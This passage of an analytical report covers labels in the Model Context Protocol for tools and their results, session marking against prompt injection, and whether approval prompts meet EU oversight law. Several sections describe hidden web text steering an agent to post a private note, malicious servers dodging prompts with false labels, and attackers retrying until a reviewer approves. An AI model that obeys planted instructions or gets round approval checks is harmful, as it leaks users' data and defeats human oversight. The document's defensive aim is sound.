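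Data can also leak without an attacker. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MCPHunt, a benchmark that measures how often agents copy credentials word for word from one server to another during ordinary work.

### Undo, outcomes and retries

The hints also lack information that an agent needs to recover from failures. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and loses the connection before the reply arrives. If the agent pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice. If it assumes the payment worked, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, the supplier may refund a payment it never received.

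Payment services commonly handle retries by having the client send the same unique key with every attempt at a payment, so the service can recognize a repeat. A server can use idempotentHint to declare that repeating a call is safe, but the hint can't carry such a key. The server's author can add a key to the tool's arguments, but a host then needs to be told how each tool uses it.

In another example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is nonrefundable. A price quote or a reservation that expires would have let the agent check the total first.

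| What the agent needs | Example | What the hints offer |
|---|---|---|
| A safe retry | A key that identifies the payment | idempotentHint, without the key |
| A check of the outcome | Whether the supplier was paid | Nothing |
| Staging | A quote or a temporary hold | Nothing |
| Undo | How to cancel, and until when | Nothing |

The 2025-11-25 revision includes an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the client a reference number for checking a call's status later. This helps the client learn the call's outcome, but the client can lose the connection before it receives the number, and canceling a task doesn't undo its effects.

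A true-or-false label for whether an action can be undone would help only a little. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports a proposed reversibleHint that would distinguish moving a file to the trash from erasing it. That could improve an approval prompt, but the label can't specify which tool restores the file or the deadline for using it. Some effects also remain after an action is undone. If an agent withdraws an offer to a supplier, the supplier may already have acted on it.

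### Where a label can be attached

A label on a tool is available before the first call, but it has to cover everything the tool might do. GitHub's get_file_contents reads both public and private projects, so an accurate label would have to mark every call as possibly returning private data. A label on the result can show whether the file came from a private project. It arrives too late to keep the text from the model, but early enough to control what the agent does next. A label for a particular call is available before the call runs and can take the call's arguments into account.

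The main proposals use all three approaches. MCP calls them Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Labels on results and requests | Draft |
| SEP-1984, Comprehensive Tool Annotations | More tool labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | unsafeOutputHint | Proposal |
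| SEP-1560 | secretHint | Proposal |
| SEP-1487 | trustedHint | Proposal |
| SEP-1862, Tool Resolution | Labels for a particular call | Draft |

A draft has a sponsor among the maintainers, and a proposal doesn't yet. The protocol's current revision includes none of the six.

The three single hints would require different levels of trust in the server. Going by their names, unsafeOutputHint and secretHint would make a host more cautious, so it could act on them without trusting the server. A trustedHint from an unknown server would be of very little use.

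### Asking about a call before making it

SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposes a request called tools/resolve. The username belongs to Sam Morrow of GitHub, whose example is a tool called manage_files that can read, write or delete. Its ordinary label has to be destructive because some of its actions are. With the proposal:

1. The model requests manage_files with the action "read".
2. The client sends the server a tools/resolve request with the tool's name and those arguments.
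3. The server returns the tool's definition again, now marked read-only.
4. The host skips the prompt and makes the real call.

If the server doesn't support the extra request, the ordinary label still applies. A client can skip the request if it wasn't going to prompt the user anyway.

This would fix the problem with execute_sql, since an honest database server could mark a SELECT as read-only and a DELETE as destructive. Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the proposal but pointed out that the server also returns the tool's argument schema, and if the schema has changed, the arguments the client just sent may no longer be valid.

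A more serious problem is that the server still writes the answer, so a dishonest server can use it to avoid the approval prompt. The client also sends the arguments before anyone has approved the call, so if they contain a private note, a malicious server receives it before the user sees a prompt. A host should therefore check whether the server is allowed to receive the data before asking it about the call.

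### Labels that travel with data

SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let a server attach five fields to a result. The sensitiveHint field gives the sensitivity level, privateHint marks private data, openWorldHint marks data from outside, maliciousActivityHint warns of a suspected attack, and attribution records where the data came from. The client would then include the relevant labels in later requests.

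The proposal also has rules for combining labels over a session. According to Dumbris, sensitivity can rise but never fall, a flag that is true for any source stays true, and the list of sources only grows. If read_note returns private data and fetch_page returns public data, the session remains private.

These rules matter because the host can't reliably tell which earlier text influenced the model's next request. GitHub's server labels single results by the same reasoning. *Package ifc*, the documentation for its labeling code, explains that a search across several projects gets one label instead of one per item because the agent can copy any item anywhere once the items are in the model's context. One private match therefore makes the whole result private.

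Even careful developers can get such a rule backward. In an earlier code change, GitHub programmers proposed labeling a whole search result public if it contained even one public match. An agent following that label could have posted the private matches publicly.

### Marking a session, step by step

Consider a host with one rule: after any tool returns untrusted content, ask the user before running a tool that can send data out. With the three tools from the example, it works like this:

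1. The agent calls read_note. The session has no mark, so the call runs.
2. The agent calls fetch_page. The result comes from a stranger's website, so the host marks the session as untrusted.
3. The hidden text persuades the model to post the note.
4. The model requests post_comment. The tool can send data out and the session has a mark, so the host shows the comment and asks the user.

The host needs only the text's source and the next tool's capabilities; it doesn't have to detect the hidden instruction. The user still has to notice the problem and refuse.

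The same rule gives worse results for other requests in the marked session:

| Next request | What the host does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Post a thank-you that the user dictated | Asks | A needless prompt |
| Fetch a page with the note's text in the address | Runs it, if fetching doesn't count as sending | The note leaks |
| Delete "tax records 2025" | Runs it | The note is gone |

Counting fetch_page as a way to send data out would stop the second leak, but the user would have to approve every page after the first. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes a prototype built with GitHub, handles this case better by letting a read-only tool that reaches the outside world run without a prompt if all its arguments are public. The agent can keep browsing, but it can't put a private note in a web address.

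A host can reduce needless prompts before comments by asking for approval only when the session contains both untrusted and private data. An agent that hasn't read any private notes can then post a thank-you comment without a prompt. However, a planted instruction could make the agent post spam or abuse under the user's name, since that needs no private data. Deletions require a separate rule for destructive tools.

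The mark also lasts until the user starts a new session, so an agent that reads one web page in the morning would need approval for every email after that. People who see that many prompts stop reading them. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a way to keep untrusted content out of the session. The owner of a project sets a minimum level of trust, and the software removes anything below it before the agent can read it. A code-review agent might see only changes that a maintainer has already merged. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public needs a lower level, so it remains exposed to untrusted content.

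### What a false label does to the policy

If fetch_page is falsely labeled as returning trusted results, the host never marks the session and the planted instruction works as before. If post_comment is falsely labeled as unable to send data out, it runs without a prompt even in a marked session. The policy therefore fails if either server's label is false.

Under the rule that marks never disappear, a malicious server can only fail to add a mark to the session. It cannot remove one that an honest server's result has added.

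The greater danger is a malicious server that receives private data as part of its normal work. Suppose the agent sends a note to a tool called fix_spelling, which is labeled as working only on the user's machine but uploads all the text it receives. The host doesn't classify the call as sending data out, so it doesn't prompt the user for approval. Only a network block or a sandbox would stop the upload.

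A host can assign the labels itself instead of relying on the server. GitHub's filter does this for GitHub data, using code outside the model to check who wrote each item and whether a maintainer endorsed it. Its makers concede that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments will still count as approved. IBM Research describes work on inferring labels from an agent's source code, configuration and behavior, which would reduce manual effort.

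*APPA (2026)*, a design for tracking data in agents, labels results from unlabeled tools "Unknown" instead of assuming that they are trusted or suspicious. A host could then treat a missing label differently from a warning, for instance by asking the administrator to label the tool once instead of asking the user at every call.

### Prototypes and measurements

Microsoft and GitHub have put result labels into working software. GitHub's server can attach trust and privacy labels to its results. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can keep a running label for the session and show an approval dialog when a call breaks a rule. Users have to turn on both features. The agent's support is experimental and covers only some tools from GitHub's server.

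The prototype can also list who may read the data. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked a question. After reading both messages, the agent can write without approval only to Alex, because only he is allowed to read both. A reply to Marco needs approval. This catches a leak that involves no attacker, but it would also delay harmless replies, such as one that only confirmed lunch.

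Microsoft writes that issues from private projects count as trusted, while GitHub's code documentation classifies all issues as untrusted because an attacker might control their text. GitHub's approach is safer, since an employee can paste a stranger's message into a private issue.

Ntousakis built a gateway called SAMOS that records whether each session has read public or private data. In the GitHub case, the agent has already read a public issue, so the gateway blocks it from opening a private project. This is one case study, and it assumes that the tools behave as described and that someone has labeled them correctly by hand.

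The most detailed numbers come from a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), which tested 13 tasks with a model that always obeys the attacker. A separate program already limited the agent to the calls each task needed. Attacks still succeeded in 23.1% of runs, but they caused little damage, an average of 0.69 on a scale of 10, because they misused permitted actions, such as writing a false report. Asking a person to approve high-severity actions brought no further improvement, since the program had already blocked the dangerous ones. Also requiring approval for lesser actions in marked sessions cut successful attacks to 8.7% and average harm to 0.26. Users would see about 0.57 approval prompts per harmless task.

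The benefit shrinks gradually as the host misses more untrusted content:

| Share of attacks in which the mark works | Average harm (of 10) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.51 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

When Aljumaily and colleagues removed the program that limits the agent's calls, severe actions occurred in every run despite marking and approval. The attacker could keep sending requests until the simulated reviewer approved one. Allowing only one approval request per session lowered the share of runs with severe actions to 17.3%.

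These results are probably too favorable to approval because the simulated reviewer starts out catching 90% of harmful requests, far more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The simulation is better evidence for how the parts interact than for how much harm a real host would prevent.

Tests with real models suggest that tracking data can interfere less with an agent's work than asking the user to confirm everything. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated known agent incidents. With GPT-5.6-luna, confirmation by a simulated user lowered task completion from 94 of 234 sessions without a defense to 7 of 27. Data-flow tracking let most tasks finish. Attacks adapted to evade the tracking still caused harm with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

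### The maintainers' five questions

In March 2026, the maintainers published five questions for judging new annotations. The table applies them to the two proposals with the clearest mechanisms.

| Question | Labels on results (SEP-1913) | Labels for a call (SEP-1862) |
|---|---|---|
| What would a client do differently? | Mark the session and ask before data leaves | Skip the prompt for a harmless call to a versatile tool |
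| Does it need trust to be useful? | Not for warnings, but yes for assurances | Yes, because its main use is to remove prompts |
| Could the existing _meta field handle it? | Yes, for software that knows the field | No, because the client needs a new request |
| Does it help with combinations of tools? | Yes, this is its main purpose | Only a little |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint for prompts, a contract if it must prevent every leak | Close to a contract, since a false answer removes the prompt |

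Developers can put their own data in the general-purpose `_meta` field. The maintainers recommend trying ideas there first, as Microsoft and GitHub's prototype does. But ordinary clients can't interpret these private fields, so labels that should work everywhere eventually need to be added to the standard.

Result labels do better on these questions, mainly because a host can use their warnings without trusting the server. Call labels make more sense for servers that a company runs itself, where the main problem is too many approval prompts.

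### A few labels or many

The best argument for a small vocabulary is that developers don't use the existing one well. Many tools have no labels, honest authors disagree about what "destructive" means, and hosts handle missing values differently. Every new field creates more chances for these problems. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, raised a more basic objection to an early draft of SEP-1984, writing that it wasn't clear to him "how a client would behave differently" with the new annotations.

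Companies that want more labels also have a good case. An administrator can't write a rule against sending private data out if no label identifies private data or the tools that send it. Dumbris reports proposals for sensitiveHint and egressHint on tools, which would supply both. Addressing the payment and booking failures that Trofimov and Novikov describe would take much more, including keys, deadlines and links between tools, which don't fit into true-or-false hints.

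A modest extension that adds labels for private data, untrusted content and sending data out seems best supported. Each label changes a specific decision, and together they cover Willison's three capabilities. Retry keys and undo would fit better in a separate transaction standard that requires servers to provide these functions, not just describe them.

The Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and Reichel, has not yet taken a position. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, 2026, puts SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 on the group's agenda, along with a proposal about which models suit which tools. The group's Model Context Protocol page still lists these questions as open: whether to label results, whether labels should change between calls, and whether to prefer a few well-defined hints or a larger vocabulary. The group can only make recommendations,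 and any change to the protocol must go through the maintainers' normal approval process.

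## Whether a confirmation prompt can meet legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classifies as high-risk, so some companies that use agents will have to show a regulator that a person oversees those agents. Recruitment is one such use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applications as an example.

Suppose an employer uses an agent that reads applications, scores each applicant and rejects the weakest by calling send_rejection, an MCP tool that sends an email. Before each call, the host shows a recruiter a prompt with the applicant's name and the text of the email.

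### Who has to provide oversight

The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the employer is the deployer. Someone who uses an agent for private purposes is not a deployer under the definition quoted in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European logging standard.

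Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, according to the current text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

Article 26 binds the deployer. In the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer's duties include these:

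- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the employer controls them.
- Tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them.

MCP itself has no legal duties, because a message format is neither a provider nor a deployer. The company that supplies the send_rejection server may have a small role. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of tools built into it to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Such a contract would give the provider a better reason to trust a tool's labels, but the rule exempts free and open-source tools, probably including many of the servers in public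 registries.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an employer can also become a provider if it takes a general-purpose system that wasn't high-risk and changes its intended purpose to a high-risk one. But if the agent's maker advertises it for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the original intended purpose. A single exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough. An employer that connects a general assistant to its applicants' files may therefore have to read the maker's marketing to find out which legal duties are its own and which are the maker's.

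Adding an approval prompt doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category. In its draft, the European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting the format of application files, but not for scoring applicants. Splitting the agent into harmless-looking components that read, score and send email doesn't avoid the category either, since the Commission assesses linked components as one system and expressly includes agents. One of the draft's examples is a background-check tool whose output largely determines who advances, even though human review is "formally part of the process".

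### When the duties begin

Neither article applies to the employer yet. The rules for recruitment were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, shows that the regulation delays the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. The new date for recruitment and the other listed uses is December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), confirms that the date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028.

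Missing standards were one reason for the delay. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal), regulators presume it meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The draft on human oversight, which the German standards institute DIN lists as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comments until October 7.

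Official guidance is also limited, and nobody can yet say with authority whether an approval prompt satisfies the law. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, but those won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a detailed but non-binding guide to Article 14.

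### Five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares each ability with the four features an agent protocol or host might offer.

| Ability | Approval prompt | Elicitation | Tool label | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Shows one call | Adds facts the server has | Describes the tool, not the scoring | Can reveal patterns |
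| Stay aware of over-reliance | May encourage it | May encourage it | No help | Can reveal hasty approvals |
| Interpret the output | Only if it shows the score and reasons | Unlikely, since the server lacks them | No help | Only afterward |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can block an email but not recall it | The same, if the host relays it | Can trigger a prompt | Shows whom to contact |
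| Stop the system | Holds one call | Holds one call | No help | No help |

The prompt's main weakness is that it appears when the agent is about to send an email, after the agent has made the important choice. If the recruiter clicks "deny", the applicant gets no rejection but stays at the bottom of the ranking. To override the system, the recruiter needs a way to move that person to the interview list. The agent might never email an applicant in 200th place, in which case it has screened them out without calling the tool, and no prompt appears.

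To interpret a rejection, the recruiter needs more than the exact arguments of the call, because a name and a polite email don't explain why the agent scored someone poorly. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the result to change. For example, the recruiter could check "With two more years of experience, this applicant would have passed" against the application and the job description. The host would have to get this explanation from the scoring system, because a model asked to justify a rejection may produce plausible reasons that had no effect on the score.

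Refusing a call also does not stop the system, because the agent can try again or move on to the next applicant. The employer therefore needs a separate control that ends the run. Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state". If the agent has sent 150 of 300 rejections, a safe state would presumably mean that no emails remain in a queue and that the employer has a clear list of who has been rejected by email.

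A label helps only by causing a prompt, and here it may not, since the MCP schema doesn't class sending an email as destructive.

Over-reliance is the hardest of the five to address with a prompt, since tired or busy people rarely refused dangerous requests in the experiments on approval. AESIA suggests adding a "forced error mode" that tests whether overseers notice mistakes. The employer could occasionally put a strong applicant among the proposed rejections, with the email disabled, and record how often recruiters object. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands worked similarly. The draft European standard has a section on testing for automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance, so such tests may become normal practice.

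Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias only by requiring that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. That seems right for approval prompts, since a recruiter who understands automation bias may still have 300 emails to approve in one morning.

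### When a click counts as a human decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to these rejections. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Explicit consent is one exception, but an applicant who has consented can still ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision.

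The employer might argue that the recruiter's click takes the rejections outside Article 22. European data protection authorities anticipated this argument in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, which require oversight to be meaningful and not just "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only a name and an email hasn't considered all the relevant data.

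Courts have also discounted nominal human review. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was not much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the agent's score could be an automated decision even though a recruiter later clicks "allow". The comparison isn't exact, because in SCHUFA one company produced the score and another used it, which left a gap in the applicant's protection that the court wanted to close.

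The United Kingdom has since written the distinction into law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

Article 14 requires that the system enable somebody to override it. These data protection tests also require that somebody really took part in the decision. An employer whose system has an excellent override button that nobody uses might therefore comply with Article 14 but still fail the data protection tests.

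### Payments, order buttons and electronic agents

European payment law is more specific about what an approval covers. Under a 2018 regulation on payment security, a bank must show an online payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code it generates must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. This requirement, which lawyers call dynamic linking, is a limited form of effect binding.

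The employer could apply the same idea by tying each approval to one applicant and one email. However, dynamic linking doesn't cover what is being bought (AP2's mandates can), so it wouldn't have shown that the ticket in the flight example was nonrefundable.

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a button that places an online order must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the consumer isn't bound by the order. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the surrounding page. A host's "Allow" or "Submit" button would probably fail this test if it served as the order button.

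A merchant's MCP server can't fix that with a form, because it controls the message and fields but not the text of the host's button. It could send the user to its own web page instead. The directive was written for people clicking buttons, so it is less clear how it applies when an agent presses the merchant's button.

American contract law requires much less. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound. A user whose agent books the wrong flight therefore can't escape the contract just because they weren't asked to approve it.

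The model law contains one rule about confirmation. If a person makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and that agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it, the person can cancel the effect of the mistake. They must meet certain conditions, such as reporting the mistake promptly and not having benefited from what they received. A seller that shows a confirmation screen removes this right. The rule covers errors by an individual, so it may not help if the user's own agent made the mistake.

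The same click thus has quite different consequences:

| Law | What it looks at | If the approval falls short |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person meaningfully took part | The decision counts as automated and needs an exception |
| EU payment rules | Whether the code matches the amount and payee | The code is invalid |
| EU order-button rule | The words on the button | The consumer isn't bound |
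| US model law on electronic transactions | Whether the person could correct an error | The person may be able to undo the mistake |

### Enough for some duties, or a way to shift blame

AESIA's guide supports the view that a prompt can satisfy part of Article 14. It recommends putting a human "in/on the loop" to provide both the ability to override and the ability to stop, and an approval prompt does this for the tool call it pauses. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and suitable intentions. A prompt gives the recruiter power over the email. If it also shows the application and the reasons for the score, it supplies many of the relevant facts.

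The structure of Article 14 also suggests that approving individual decisions should count toward human oversight. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For other systems, oversight measures have to match the risk and the system's autonomy. A recruiter who approves each rejection with the application open is therefore doing something the Act doesn't expressly demand.

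Critics reply that a person who approves an automated system's actions mainly absorbs the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, because they take responsibility for a failure despite having had little control over the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them and, worse, that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

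In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a specialist named Walter makes a similar complaint, that too many people treat oversight "as a panacea". AESIA's guide shows how easily responsibility can shift to the people operating a system. Its introduction assigns final responsibility to people at both the provider and the deployer, but its passage on over-reliance assigns it to "the people who interact with the high-risk system".

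The AI Act limits how far employers can shift responsibility to the person who clicks "approve", because its duties bind companies. If a recruiter approves 300 unfair rejections, the employer still has to show that the recruiter had the training, authority and time to refuse, and the provider has to show that the design made refusal realistic. The employer could discipline the recruiter but would keep its own duty. The critics have a stronger case about private users. Someone who approves a purchase or a deletion at home has no trained overseer and usually no high-risk rules to rely on, and a record of their click may be the best evidence against them.

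A prompt is therefore most defensible as one part of oversight, for actions that are few, easy to understand and cannot be undone. It soon becomes harder to defend as the number of approvals grows. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds with the most effective approval screen. At that speed, approving 300 rejections would take about two and three-quarter hours, not counting the time to read the applications. The employer would probably do better to have recruiters review the ranking, looking closely at borderline cases and a random sample of the rest, and then approve the emails as a batch with a fixed list of names.

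### What would prove that someone oversaw the agent

According to IAPP, companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organizational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who was supposed to review the rejections. The employer would need a record of each decision to show that somebody reviewed them, and MCP's messages contain only part of that record.

| What the record should show | Whether MCP supplies it |
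|---|---|
| The exact email the agent sent | Yes, in the tools/call message, if somebody stores it |
| The applicant's score and the reasons | No, unless the agent passes them to the tool |
| What the recruiter saw | A server's form, but not the host's own prompt |
| Who approved, and with what authority and training | No |
| Whether the recruiter changed anything, and how long it took | Only the answers to a server's form |
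| Whether anyone later reversed the rejection | Only if a tool call did it |

The host has to supply most of the rest. Codex's exported approval records partly help because they distinguish a user's decision from a configuration setting. A signature from the recruiter's device would make such a record harder to forge, but Kodathala and colleagues found no agent runtime whose approval records an outsider could verify. The employer has to supply training records and job descriptions.

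The AI Act's logging rules only partly fill the gap. They require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but expressly require the names of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. The draft from CEN-CENELEC likewise has a heading for "natural persons involved in review" only in its biometric part. An employer could therefore keep every log listed in the draft and still be unable to show which recruiter approved a rejection. A related international standard on AI logging is also unfinished, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists its publication for June 2027, less than six months before the recruitment rules begin.

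More logging also means storing more personal data about applicants and recruiters. Data protection law can override Article 26's six-month minimum, so the employer has to decide how much of each application it needs to keep and for how long. It could store a fingerprint of the screen the recruiter saw, along with the score and the decision, and delete the full application earlier. That would save space and protect privacy, but a fingerprint is useful only while someone has a copy of the original screen to compare it with.

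A detailed log can also count against the employer. If it shows that a recruiter approved 300 rejections in ten minutes, or one every two seconds, that is strong evidence that nobody reviewed them. A log with only the word "approved" would hide this, so regulators should want to see times, refusal rates and the results of tests with planted errors. Similarly, under EU payment law, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it.
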